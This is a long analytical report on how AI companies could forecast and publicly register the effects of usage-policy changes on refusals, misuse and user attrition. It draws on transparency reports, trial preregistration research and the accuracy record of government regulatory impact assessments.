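Comparisons between companies are even harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the same six months, more than eight times Anthropic's number. OpenAI may have more abuse on its service, it may have more users who upload images, or it may search for abuse more thoroughly.

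#### Better measures of misuse

To estimate actual misuse, a company can draw a random sample of conversations and have reviewers check every one in the sample, whether or not a classifier flagged it. The share of violations in the sample is an estimate of the share in all traffic, and improving the classifier doesn't change that estimate.

Violations are rare, so measuring how often they occur takes a large sample. If reviewers find 100 violations, the margin of error is about 20% in either direction, because the random variation in a count is roughly its square root (here 10) and a 95% range extends about twice that far each way. To find 100 violations, they need to read 100,000 conversations if one in 1,000 breaks a rule, or five million at the 0.002% rate that Anthropic found for its election rules. Language models can do most of this reading, with people checking a portion, but the company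 then has to use the same model and instructions before and after the policy change.

The company can reduce the work by sampling unevenly. Reviewers might look at one in ten of the conversations that a classifier finds suspicious and one in 10,000 of the rest, then weight the results to match real traffic. Each violation they find among the rest then counts as 10,000, so a handful can dominate the estimate. The company can't leave these violations out, because they are the ones its normal systems miss.

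A company could also measure its detection rate directly by paying testers to break a rule from ordinary-looking accounts and counting how many its enforcement team catches. If the team catches 30% of the testers before a change and 60% after it, a doubling of detected misuse probably doesn't mean that misuse itself has risen. The testers may behave differently from real offenders, and the company would have to keep the test secret from the enforcement team.

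Counts also treat a fake restaurant review and a plot to attack a school as one violation each. Companies do write about severe cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from cyberattacks to biological misuse. But Anthropic says these cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The number of case studies therefore depends on what its investigators found interesting, so forecasting it would be nearly useless.

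A severity-weighted count would be better. The company could, for example, define four levels in advance and give each violation 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points according to the harm it caused or could have caused. The weights are subjective, and one extra case at the top level would outweigh hundreds at the bottom. Publishing a forecast for each level would avoid most of that problem and let readers apply their own weights.

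### Users who leave

Attrition is hard to measure from cancellations alone. A company knows how many paying subscribers cancel each day and can ask them why, but people on annual plans may leave months after the rule that annoyed them, and people on free plans have nothing to cancel. Business customers often use models from several companies and can move most of their work to a rival without closing an account.

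Reduced use captures more of this. A company could count the people who were active in a four-week period before the change and whose use fell by more than half in a later four-week period. Many people's use falls that much in any month because they finished a project or went on holiday, so the forecast should predict the increase over the usual share. A later part of the scheme has to separate the effect of the rule from the effects of prices and rival products.

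If the company measures normal use in the weeks just before a new policy takes effect, it will underestimate attrition, because some users who dislike a rule will leave as soon as they hear about it. Anthropic announced its latest policy 35 days before it took effect, and OpenAI gave 30 days' notice, so those users would already be missing from the baseline.

A count of departing users also has to exclude accounts the company banned. If Anthropic counted every account that went inactive in the first half of 2026 as a departure, it would include the 11.4 million accounts it banned, enough to obscure almost any voluntary response to a rule.

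The revenue lost through those removals is also useful to measure. Anthropic estimated that customers whose use violated its rules accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and warned that tighter restrictions on them could slow its growth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reported the estimate from the company's S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public.

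If Anthropic expelled all these customers and none returned under another name, it would lose that revenue. It would lose less if it warned them and they kept using Claude for legitimate work, which may be most of what they pay for. The estimate is far higher than the 0.002% of conversations that broke the election rules, but the two figures don't conflict. The estimate includes all the revenue from any customer who broke any rule, while the 0.002% counts only single conversations that broke a few specific rules. The choice of unit matters so much that a company could make its misuse problem look small by publishing the share of conversations instead of the revenue figure.

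Outsiders mostly have to rely on analytics firms' estimates of app downloads, uninstalls and website visits. These can detect large departures of users, as they did when the blogging site Tumblr banned adult content on 17 December 2018. One firm, SimilarWeb, estimated that visits fell 29%, from about 521 million that December to about 370 million in February. February is three days shorter, so visits per day fell less, by about 21%. Some people may also have visited more than usual in December to save their posts.

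Tumblr's ban removed the main reason some people used the site. Few changes to an AI company's usage policy do that, and a loss of 1% or 2% of users would be too small to distinguish from error in such estimates. Website and app data also leave out developers who use the API, who were among those most upset about Fable 5's hidden safeguard. Even among these developers, public anger is a poor guide to who will leave, because someone who complains that a model has lost their trust may keep paying for it if the alternatives are worse.

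### What transparency reports provide

A forecast is easier to resolve if the company already publishes the figure on a regular schedule. Anthropic's Transparency Hub does this for bans, appeals and reports to NCMEC. Its last four half-yearly updates are dated 23 to 58 days after the period ended, and the company keeps older versions online, so a forecaster can set a deadline in the resolution rule with some confidence. The main gaps are the number of active accounts and a breakdown of bans by rule. Publishing both would help forecasters more than any new kind of report.

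A second source is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires some online services to publish reports on how they moderate content, using templates set by the European Commission. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025, with the figures in a separate spreadsheet. Fixed templates help because they prevent a company from quietly redefining a category. But the report covers only the Claude.ai features that fall under the law, and Anthropic notes that the format doesn't always suit this kind of service. Part of the data concerns web addresses that Anthropic or its search provider blocked, which has little to do with most of the usage policy. The eight-month period also includes time before and after the September 2025 rewrite.

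On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would publish a Community Safety Report on violence prevention and other safety issues every six months from early 2027. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes several new restrictions introduced in the same announcement. ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons, even when a question looks harmless. It will also be able to end a chat with someone who seems fixated on violence.

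These restrictions would suit a forecast well. OpenAI could predict how many chats ChatGPT will end automatically in a month, and how many adults will have to prove their age because its age-prediction system mistakes them for teenagers. The second figure is a fair measure of how many people the new weapons rule affects by accident. However, Rijo points out that OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing chats ended or errors in age prediction, or listed any other metrics for the report. The first edition will cover July to December 2026, but the restrictions weren't due to start until some weeks after the announcement. Most of the period will therefore predate them, and a single half-yearly total couldn't show their effect.

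OpenAI gave only one figure, for its third-quarter referrals to law enforcement, and gave no baseline for it. Rijo notes that OpenAI also didn't say which countries' authorities received the referrals, how many led to arrests or how many conversations it had monitored. Even an arrest doesn't show whether a referral was right. OpenAI cited a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his son. He spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt, and his lawyer says investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's criteria for a referral are flexible, so a higher total next quarter could mean more threats, better detection or a lower threshold.

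AI companies generally disclose little. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers grade AI developers on what they make public, gave companies an average of 40 out of 100 in 2025, down from 58 a year earlier. The researchers found that companies disclosed especially little about the use and impact of their models after release, which would include most enforcement data.

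The ranking below is based on whether a figure would settle a forecast without much argument and whether a wrong forecast would reveal anything about the rule. Account bans would settle a forecast easily, but a wrong forecast about them would reveal little about the rule. Random audits rank second, even though no outsider can run one, because they are the only entry that estimates actual misuse.

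| Rank | Outcome | Who can see the data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusals of benign and harmful prompts in a frozen test set written for the changed rule | The company, and outsiders who run their own prompts through the API | The prompts may not resemble real requests |
| 2 | Violations per million conversations in a random audit, by severity | The company | Rare violations require enormous samples |
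| 3 | Increase in the share of customers who cancel or halve their use | The company | Prices and rival products also affect it |
| 4 | Share of ban appeals that succeed | Everyone, twice a year, for Anthropic | The company decides the appeals |
| 5 | App downloads and website visits | Everyone, through analytics firms | Small losses are invisible, and API customers are missing |
| 6 | Number of banned accounts | Everyone, twice a year, for Anthropic | Growth, detection and bulk fake accounts swamp the effect of a rule |
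| 7 | Referrals to law enforcement | The company, which publishes totals when it chooses | The company sets the threshold |
| 8 | Published case studies of misuse | Everyone | The company selects the cases |

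## Recording the forecast before the change

A company that records its forecasts only in an internal memo can decide, once the results are in, which forecasts to mention and what the vague ones meant. Medical researchers used to have the same freedom, but since about 2000 they have increasingly had to register their trials in public databases. Their experience is probably the best evidence of the effects of a dated record.

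### What registration did in science

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones.

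A large heart trial measures many things, such as deaths, strokes and blood pressure. Without registration, researchers could wait for the results and then present whichever measure had improved as the main one. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 registered trials had a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If researchers had been free to present those as the main results, the success rate might have been close to what it was before 2000.

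This is a before-and-after comparison, so something other than registration may explain the drop. Ordinary heart care improved, which makes it harder to show that a new drug adds any benefit, and the institute took a more direct part in the later trials. Tougher comparisons are a less likely explanation, because about 60% of the trials in both periods compared the drug with a placebo. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design doesn't allow causal conclusions.

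Psychology has a stricter procedure, the registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary studies. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary studies. Registered reports both fix the hypothesis in advance and guarantee publication, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. Psychologists may also choose this format for riskier ideas. A company would need to fix its forecast and commit to publishing the result anyway, since an exact forecast is of little use if the company publishes only the results it likes.

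Registration without detail seems to achieve little. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test results from randomised trials in 15 economics journals. They looked for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one is statistically significant. Registered trials showed about as much of it as unregistered ones. Trials that had also registered a complete plan of the analysis showed less. (The main comparison counted a trial as pre-registered if its authors had registered it before it ended, so some of them could have seen data first.)

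### Twenty forecasts and three successes

Even a detailed record doesn't stop researchers from departing from it. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015, comparing the outcomes in each article with those the researchers had specified before the trial began. Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that the articles didn't declare. The articles correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and each added an average of 5.4 outcomes without saying they were new.

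Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Two of the five journals rejected every letter. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that interested readers could compare the documents for themselves. That comparison took the team between one and seven hours per trial.

A company can make poor forecasts look good by forecasting twenty outcomes and discussing only the three that went well. Suppose its staff understand so little that each range they forecast has only a 30% chance of containing the result. If the outcomes are independent, the company still has a 96% chance of getting at least three right, and it could write a convincing blog post about those three. If it registered all twenty forecasts, a determined reader could find the other seventeen, but most readers wouldn't look for them.

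The company should commit to publishing one results table, on a fixed date, with a row for every forecast in the original order. It could also name two or three main forecasts in advance, as researchers do with the main outcomes of a clinical trial. The company then couldn't replace a main forecast that failed with a correct one about a minor outcome.

Somebody also needs to be responsible for comparing the table with the record. Giving the record to people who are already reviewing something else may not be enough. Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End-Points of Randomised Trials (the PRE-REPORT study)*, tested this at 13 high-impact medical journals by giving peer reviewers the registered outcomes of the trials they were assessing. Agreement between registered and published outcomes was 6 percentage points lower with the extra information, with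 a margin of error from 27 points lower to 15 points higher. The information could therefore have helped somewhat, but there is no sign that it did.

### What the record has to contain

The economist Jason Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes that AI systems with access to the labs' internal data should forecast catastrophes, and that high probabilities should trigger regulation. He wants these forecasts to be as specific as contracts on a prediction market, where people bet money on events and ambiguous wording leads to disputes. His template specifies the condition under which the forecast applies, the outcome and its threshold, the deadline, the population, and the role the AI model must have played in the outcome.

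In a forecast about a usage policy, the condition is the rule itself, so the record should include the full text of the old and new rules rather than a link to a page the company can edit.

The deadline deserves more care than it usually gets. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, a study of trials in digestive and liver medicine, found major discrepancies in 76 of 285 registered trials. The most common, in 32 trials, was reporting the main outcome at a different time from the one registered. If refusals fell for two months and then rose, a company could easily do the same by reporting the result after 60 days when it had forecast 90.

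The measurement instructions need as much detail as the forecast. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of an experiment testing language models for anchoring, the human tendency to let an arbitrary number influence an estimate. The versions differed in such things as the model, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. Her preregistration template therefore requires the exact model version, the prompts word for word, and a rule for handling refusals.

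Vaccaro also requires researchers to disclose their pilot tests. This matters for refusals because a company can privately run its test set on the new system, get 2.4%, and then "forecast" 2% to 3%. That range would still be a forecast for the following months, but readers should know how much the company had already seen.

Finally, the record should state the company's reasons for its forecast. For example, a company may expect fewer refusals because its new classifier allows more campaign material. If the classifier changes nothing, but a new model refuses fewer requests of every kind, refusals may still fall within the forecast range even though the company misunderstood the effect of its own rule.

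### A completed template

Suppose a lab has banned campaign messages aimed at particular groups of voters, and now wants to allow them. (The lab, the rule and all the figures are invented.) The lab registers three forecasts on the day it announces the change. The first table applies to all three.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Registered | 1 February 2027 |
| Old rule | "Do not use our products to write campaign messages for particular groups of voters." |
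| New rule | "You may write campaign messages for groups of voters, but not for named individuals. Messages must not deceive voters." |
| Takes effect | 1 March 2027 |
| Product | The consumer app, with all its safeguards |
| Population | Adults in the United States who write in English |
| Horizon | 90 days, ending on 30 May 2027 |
| Results | The lab publishes all three in one table by 30 June 2027, and the first published figures count |
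| Missing results | If a figure is still missing on 31 July 2027, a range counts as a miss and the yes-or-no question resolves as "yes" |
| Already known | In January, a draft of the new safeguards declined 24 of 1,000 benign election requests |
| Changes to the rule | Any new edit to the election rules that takes effect before 30 May voids all three forecasts, and the lab publishes interim results |

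| | Benign refusals | Misuse | Attrition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Share of benign election requests that the app declines | Will an audit find at least 250 conversations that break the rules on deceiving voters? | Share of paying subscribers who cancel or cut their use by more than half |
| Data source | 10,000 real requests saved in January, which the lab reruns on 30 May | A random sample of 50,000 election conversations from 1 March to 29 May | Subscribers active from 4 to 31 January, whose use the lab compares with 3 to 30 May |
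| How to count | A reply without a usable answer is a refusal, even if a fallback model wrote it | Reviewers use the January instructions and the deception rules as they stood in January | The lab leaves out accounts that it banned |
| Figure before the change | 4.0% | 200 in a January sample of the same size | 12.0% over the previous period of the same length |
| Forecast | 2.0% to 3.0%, with 90% probability | Yes, with 15% probability | 11.5% to 13.0%, with 90% probability |
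| Reason | The new safeguards allow group messages, but the model will remain cautious about some groups | Most people who want to deceive voters could already get around the old rule | Few subscribers work on campaigns, and only some of the others will object strongly |

"Benign" needs a fixed meaning because some requests, such as one for a leaflet aimed at pensioners, broke the old rule but comply with the new one. The lab labels all 10,000 saved requests under the new rule. Its old system declined 400 of them, or 4.0%, including some that the old rule required it to decline. If the lab had used the old labels for January and the new ones for May, it would have compared two different sets of requests.

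The forecast range is 200 to 300 refusals, inclusive. The test uses whatever system is live on 30 May, so a new model in April could also affect the result. The forecast is for the number of refusals, not the rule's effect on that number.

For the misuse question, reviewers keep using the January instructions because the new rule mentions deception, which might lead them to count more of it. The threshold of 250 is far enough above 200 that the count would seldom reach it by chance if the true rate stayed the same.

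### Dates and sealed forecasts

If the lab posts these tables only on its own website, it could change them later. An outside registry keeps its own dated copy. Vaccaro recommends established platforms such as OSF Registries, which holds more than 100,000 registrations, mostly from researchers. The lab should also say which copy is binding, since copies can differ. For one trial, Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of planned outcomes, in two registries and a protocol, all from the same period.

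A good registry keeps every version as well, but this only helps people who check the earlier ones. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (Forbes, Lackey and colleagues, 2026) compared the first and latest entries for 54 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, using its version history. Researchers had substantially changed the outcomes in 51 of them, nearly always after the trial had finished collecting data for its main outcome, and in 19 cases after publication. Many of the edits only made a definition more specific, and some were surely harmless. Still, in about 90% of the 51 trials, the researchers did not acknowledge the changes in either the registry entry or the article.

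Some forecasts shouldn't be public from the start. If a company announced that it expected to catch only a fifth of fake campaign accounts, the people running them would learn that their odds were good. The company can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the forecast before the change and the forecast itself afterwards. A hash is a short code that a standard formula computes from a text. Changing a single comma produces a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly work out the text from the code. Once the forecast is public, anyone can recompute the code and check that it matches.

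Anthropic (2026) already does this for security flaws that its models find in other people's software. On 2 November 2026, its public ledger had 7,349 entries. Until Anthropic tells a program's maintainers about a flaw, the ledger shows only a hash and a date for it. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash and date stay in the ledger with a note.

The dates come from Anthropic's own records, however, and Anthropic says they can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. That may be good enough for security flaws, but a sealed forecast is useful only if its date can be trusted. A company should register the hash with an outside body on the same day, or use a timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the time it arrived.

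Forecasts are also easier to guess than security flaws. If outsiders know the template and that both ends of the range are multiples of 0.1% between 0% and 10%, there are only about 5,000 possible ranges. A computer could hash every one in under a second and see which code matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before hashing it, and publishing the string later with the forecast.

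A dishonest company could seal ten forecasts of the same outcome, one for each possible result, and open only the one that came true. To rule this out, a company has to number its sealed forecasts, say publicly which outcome each one covers, and set a date for opening them all. Any it doesn't open should count as wrong. A sealed forecast also can't inform the debate before a rule takes effect, so companies should seal only the forecasts that would help someone break the rules if published.

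### When the policy changes midway

Suppose that on 14 April, after a scandal over fake leaflets, the lab bans campaign messages aimed at first-time voters. The template voids all three forecasts, because if they still counted, the lab would have a reason to keep a bad rule until 30 May.

But this means that if the lab sees in mid-May that refusals are still at 3.6%, it could escape a miss by making a trivial edit to the election rules. The template therefore requires the lab, before an edit takes effect, to rerun the 10,000 saved requests on the existing system, audit a sample of the conversations so far, and publish these interim results next to the void forecasts. The attrition figure would be hard to interpret after six weeks, but the other two would show roughly whether their forecasts were on track. If most of a lab's void forecasts were heading for a miss, readers should trust the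 rest of its record less.

The forecasts stay in force when the lab edits other parts of the policy or changes the model or its safeguards. It's best to settle this in the template, because the lab may be tempted to treat an inconvenient model update as a change of policy. Vaccaro similarly allows researchers running experiments in stages to adapt the design as they go, provided they write down the rules for doing so beforehand.

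The lab should treat mistakes in the record differently. If it discovers in May that 300 of its 10,000 saved requests weren't benign, it should publish the refusal rate with and without them. Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article declared the change, because researchers often have good reasons to change outcomes. They added two outcomes at the end of their own study and said that they hadn't planned them.

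The lab should register a separate forecast for the April rule, with a new number, before the rule takes effect. A lab that has to close a loophole within hours shouldn't wait for a forecast, but it can register one a few days later and list the data it had already seen.

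## How governments predict a rule's effects and review them later

Since 1981, US presidents have required federal agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of proposed rules, and the UK and the EU have similar systems. Officials write up these estimates in a regulatory impact assessment, which also compares the rule with its alternatives. Researchers have since checked some of the estimates, so an AI company that wants to forecast the effects of a new usage policy can see how accurate such forecasts usually are.

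### What goes into an assessment

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) uses an invented example that can illustrate most of the steps. An industry has 100 plants that each emit 100 units of pollution a day. The government is considering a limit of 25 units, which would cost each plant $200,000.

Officials first describe the problem, in this case the harm from the pollution and why the plants won't fix it themselves. They then estimate the baseline, which is what would happen without a new rule. If nothing else is due to change, that is 10,000 units a day. Next they list the options, such as the limit of 25, a looser limit, a tax on emissions, and doing nothing. They estimate each option's costs and benefits relative to the baseline. The limit of 25 would cost $20 million and remove 7,500 units, or about $2,667 per unit. To put the benefits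 in dollars, officials also have to estimate how much illness those units cause and what avoiding that illness is worth.

All of these figures are uncertain. As Fraas and Lutter explain, the 2003 US instructions, Circular A-4, require a formal analysis of the uncertainty if a rule's annual costs or benefits exceed $1 billion. Agencies must also calculate net benefits at discount rates of 3% and 7%, which reduce the weight of future costs and benefits. A benefit of $1 billion in 30 years counts as about $410 million today at 3%, and about $130 million at 7%.

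The Biden administration rewrote these instructions in 2023 and lowered the standard rate to 2%, which makes the same benefit worth about $550 million. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 version. This greatly reduced the estimated value of rules with distant benefits, even though their predicted effects had not changed. An AI company can avoid this problem by forecasting refusals, violations and departures separately, without converting them into money.

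Trump's order also required agencies to identify at least ten existing rules to repeal for each new one. A second order, in February 2025, extended the White House's review of significant rules to those issued by independent regulators.

US agencies then normally publish a proposed rule and take comments before they adopt it. The European Commission usually consults the public for 12 weeks, and its Regulatory Scrutiny Board can send a weak assessment back. In the UK, the independent Regulatory Policy Committee checks the analysis. *RPC publishes its corporate report for 2024 to 2025* (2025) describes the committee's move to a new framework, under which it examines the reasons for a rule and the choice of options earlier than before. This earlier review may help with an old complaint, repeated in the *Consumer's Guide to Regulatory Impact Analysis*, that some assessments seem to justify decisions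 officials have already made.

The last step is to set a review date. UK law generally requires a review within five years for regulations with significant effects.

A company could borrow the list of options as well as the numbers. The completed template for campaign messages has no row for alternatives the lab rejected, such as allowing group messages only for registered campaigns. Including "do nothing" would be particularly useful, because the lab would then have to write down what it expected under the old rule.

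### How accurate the estimates were

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared agencies' cost estimates for 28 rules, mostly on the environment and workplace safety, with estimates that researchers made after the rules took effect. The agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3. They did better on unit costs, such as the cost of removing one unit of pollution. Unit cost estimates for rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) were often accurate, and those that were wrong were too high about as often as too low.

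The two results are consistent because many rules did less than the agencies expected. If only half the plants in the example obeyed the limit, the total cost would be $10 million instead of $20 million. The cost forecast would be too high, but the rule would also remove only half as much pollution as expected.

The 1999 version, which covered 25 rules, explains the method. An estimate counted as accurate if the later figure was within 25% of it, or within the agency's own error range. Harrington and colleagues searched the literature and consulted more than 50 experts to find rules with usable data. Some experts were sure that detailed evidence existed for a particular rule, but the researchers couldn't find it.

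*Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005), from the White House Office of Management and Budget, was the largest check up to that time and also covered benefits. It examined 47 federal rules from 1975 to 1996 for which someone had published later evidence, using the same 25% standard.

| Estimate | About right | Too high | Too low | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 18 | 19 | 2 | 8 |
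| Costs | 12 | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Benefits relative to costs | 11 | 22 | 14 | 0 |

Agencies overestimated benefits much more often than they underestimated them. The results also overstate how well agencies forecast benefits, because 12 of the 18 accurate benefit estimates were for pesticide bans. Those estimates counted the reduction in pesticide use as the benefit, which a ban achieves more or less by definition. Without those 12, only 6 of 27 benefit estimates were about right.

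Some predictions were far off. The EPA overestimated the cost of restricting one pesticide on strawberries by a factor of 24. OSHA overestimated the benefits of a formaldehyde rule for metal foundries by a factor of at least ten. Later research found no benefit from OSHA's rules on logging, scaffolds and electric power generation.

A decision can be good even if the forecast behind it was wrong. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, overstated how many lives airbags would save at least threefold, but airbags were still a relatively good investment by researchers' corrected estimates. The Office of Management and Budget argues that many decisions would be the same despite errors of this size, because officials often have only a few realistic options.

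In *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* (2006), the economist Winston Harrington called another report on the cost of regulation "deeply problematic" and the budget office's before-and-after comparison only "slightly less so". According to a summary by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, Harrington looked at 61 rules and found that the ratio of benefits to costs was about as predicted for 16, higher for 24 and lower for 21. On those figures, agencies exaggerate both costs and benefits, but without consistently favouring their rules.

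#### Too high on average, or just often

Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, points out that counting how many estimates were too high is a poor test of bias. Suppose an agency adopts ten similar rules, of which nine cost $80 million each and the tenth costs $280 million. The average is $100 million, so an agency that forecast $100 million for each rule would be right on average but too high nine times out of ten. Dividing each forecast by the actual cost and averaging the results would give 1.16, which looks like a bias of 16%.

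Simpson used a regression instead and couldn't reject the hypothesis that the estimates were unbiased. He had only 18 usable cases, so he could easily have missed a moderate bias. His main conclusion is that the estimates were inaccurate, whether or not they were biased.

Detected misuse is probably distributed like Simpson's costs, with many quiet months and an occasional huge operation. If so, a forecast of the average will be too high in most months, so a company should say whether its figure is an average or a median.

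Later research has found much the same. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) reports 34 comparisons from nine new case studies, with a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. Individual results varied widely. The EPA predicted the fall in chloroform pollution from pulp and paper mills almost exactly. But under its renewable fuel standard, the prices of tradable fuel credits exceeded the agency's cost estimates by as much as 1,400% in both 2013 and 2014. Those prices put an upper limit on the added cost of fuel.

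### Why the estimates were wrong

People who have to follow a rule often find a cheaper way to do it than officials expected. When US officials considered a limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle, they expected that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. After the limit took effect, farmers changed their methods and destroyed three animals. Similarly, when gases that damage the ozone layer were restricted, manufacturers found a substitute for refrigeration that officials hadn't expected to work.

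Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, examined 28 published studies of 13 major EPA rules. For nearly 70% of the rules, companies complied in substantially different ways from those the agency had predicted. An AI company should expect similar surprises from millions of anonymous users. Some will rephrase their requests, some will switch to a rival model, and a few will use the new rule in ways the company never considered.

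Officials also got the baseline wrong. Estimates for a law on sulphur dioxide left out about two million tons of reductions that would have happened anyway, partly because railway deregulation made low-sulphur coal cheaper to ship. OSHA greatly overestimated how many workers its cotton dust rule would affect.

Other errors came from the rule-making process. Agencies often soften a rule after public comments, sometimes days before they adopt it, and don't always update the cost estimate. Some calculate the highest plausible cost because they expect a challenge in court. Industry also has a stronger incentive to complain about a low estimate than anyone has to complain about a high one. On benefits, the Office of Management and Budget notes that organisations tend to produce information that favours what they want to do. An AI company has the same incentive when it forecasts how much misuse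 a new rule will prevent.

A total can also be right by accident. In another version of the pollution example, the industry turns out to have 200 plants, each emits only 50 units before the rule, and compliance costs $100,000 per plant. The total cost is still the predicted $20 million, but every figure behind it is wrong, and each unit removed costs $4,000 instead of $2,667. This is a good reason for a company to register the parts of a forecast (how many people will make a certain kind of request, and what share the model will decline) as well as the total.

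#### Which rules get checked

These rules are not a random sample. The 47 rules in the 2005 review are fewer than a tenth of the major rules from the period, and some large agencies don't appear at all. Researchers study rules for which data exist, often rules for power plants, because government agencies collect detailed figures on each plant. They may also prefer rules likely to produce a publishable result.

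Eight of the 25 rules in the 1999 study used market incentives such as tradable permits, although such rules were a tiny share of all regulation. Harrington and colleagues suggest that these rules were overrepresented because permit prices are easy to observe and because economists are especially interested in how their own idea performs. Agencies overestimated the costs of seven of the eight rules.

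The 2005 review and the published Harrington study also don't independently confirm each other, because the review includes 15 of the study's 28 rules. Morgenstern and his colleagues tried to reduce the problem by examining whole classes of rules, but gave up because the data weren't good enough.

The studies show fairly clearly that large errors are common, but they are weaker evidence about the direction of those errors. A company that reports a result for every forecast in its record would avoid this kind of selection.

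### Promised reviews and overdue ones

A UK post-implementation review is meant to show whether a regulation worked. Under Regulatory Policy Committee guidance (2019), departments assess how far the policy achieved its objectives and met its success criteria. Fewer than 40% of regulations have a review by the required deadline, although a review is generally a legal duty, according to the committee's *Defra improves performance on Post Implementation Reviews, but other departments lag behind* (2025).

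Outside pressure seems to help get reviews published. In March 2023, an environmental watchdog reported that the government had failed to publish at least 80 reviews of environmental measures, and criticized the environment department, Defra, for a backlog of 56. The minister made a commitment in Parliament, and by February 2025 the committee was praising Defra's progress.

The committee then turned to the rest of government. In April 2025 it counted 85 overdue reviews, more than 40% of them on transport measures, and obtained commitments from the top officials of the eight departments with the largest backlogs (*Update on progress against Departments' evaluation commitments*, 2025). The improvement didn't last, and in May 2026 the Regulatory Policy Committee urged departments to complete new reviews on time as well as manage the old ones (*Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews*,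 2026).

Even a completed review may change nothing. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *From review to reform* (June 2026) says that feedback, the stage at which the findings should influence new policy, "too often gets missed".

The US record is no better. Every president since Jimmy Carter has urged agencies to review their existing rules, but agencies rarely measure what a rule cost and achieved. Reviews take staff time and may embarrass the agency. Fraas and colleagues recommend choosing the outcomes, methods and data for the review when the agency adopts the rule, because otherwise researchers can do a thorough review only if suitable data happen to exist.

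NHTSA is an encouraging exception. It had the best forecasting record of the agencies in the 2005 review, and it had done the later evaluations of six of its eight rules itself. It wasn't lenient, since it found that it had overestimated the benefits of the third brake light by a factor of eight. Eight rules are too few to prove that regular evaluation improves an agency's forecasts, but it's plausible that staff take more care over their estimates when they expect to check them later.

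### A yearly evaluation

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the UK's official economic and budget forecasts. A 2011 law requires it to assess their accuracy at least once a year. It publishes the results in its *Forecast Evaluation Report*, which breaks down the errors by cause. For example, the government may have borrowed more than forecast because ministers announced new spending after the forecast, or because the OBR misjudged the economy.

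The OBR's task is easier than a department's. It forecasts the same quantities repeatedly, and official statistics show what happened. Ministers choose the policies, so the OBR doesn't have to defend them. A department that reviews a rule after five years may find that the people who wrote the original estimate have left and that nobody collected the data.

Evaluating forecasts every year doesn't guarantee that forecasters learn quickly. The OBR overestimated productivity growth for most of its existence and said so in its reports. In November 2025 it finally cut its medium-term forecast by 0.3 percentage points, to 1% a year. But critics could follow the whole series of errors, which they can't do when an organisation publishes one forecast and never returns to it.

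An AI company could adopt the same kind of calendar. Anthropic already publishes figures on bans and appeals every six months. Each time, it could also evaluate all the forecasts that had come due, which would make a missing evaluation obvious. Scoring a forecast of the refusal rate would still be easier than scoring a forecast of one rule's effect on it, just as the OBR can check its forecast of total tax revenue more easily than its estimate of what one tax change raised.

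### Laws triggered by a company's own change

Governments mostly assess their own rules, but three recent laws require companies to assess or explain changes that the companies make themselves.

| Law | Trigger | What the company must do | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act (2023) | Before a significant change to a service's design or operation | Assess how the change affects the risks from illegal content, and the risks to children if they are likely to use the service | Services where users share content with each other, and search services |
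| EU Digital Services Act (2022), Article 34 | Every year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks | Assess risks to such things as fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission designates them |
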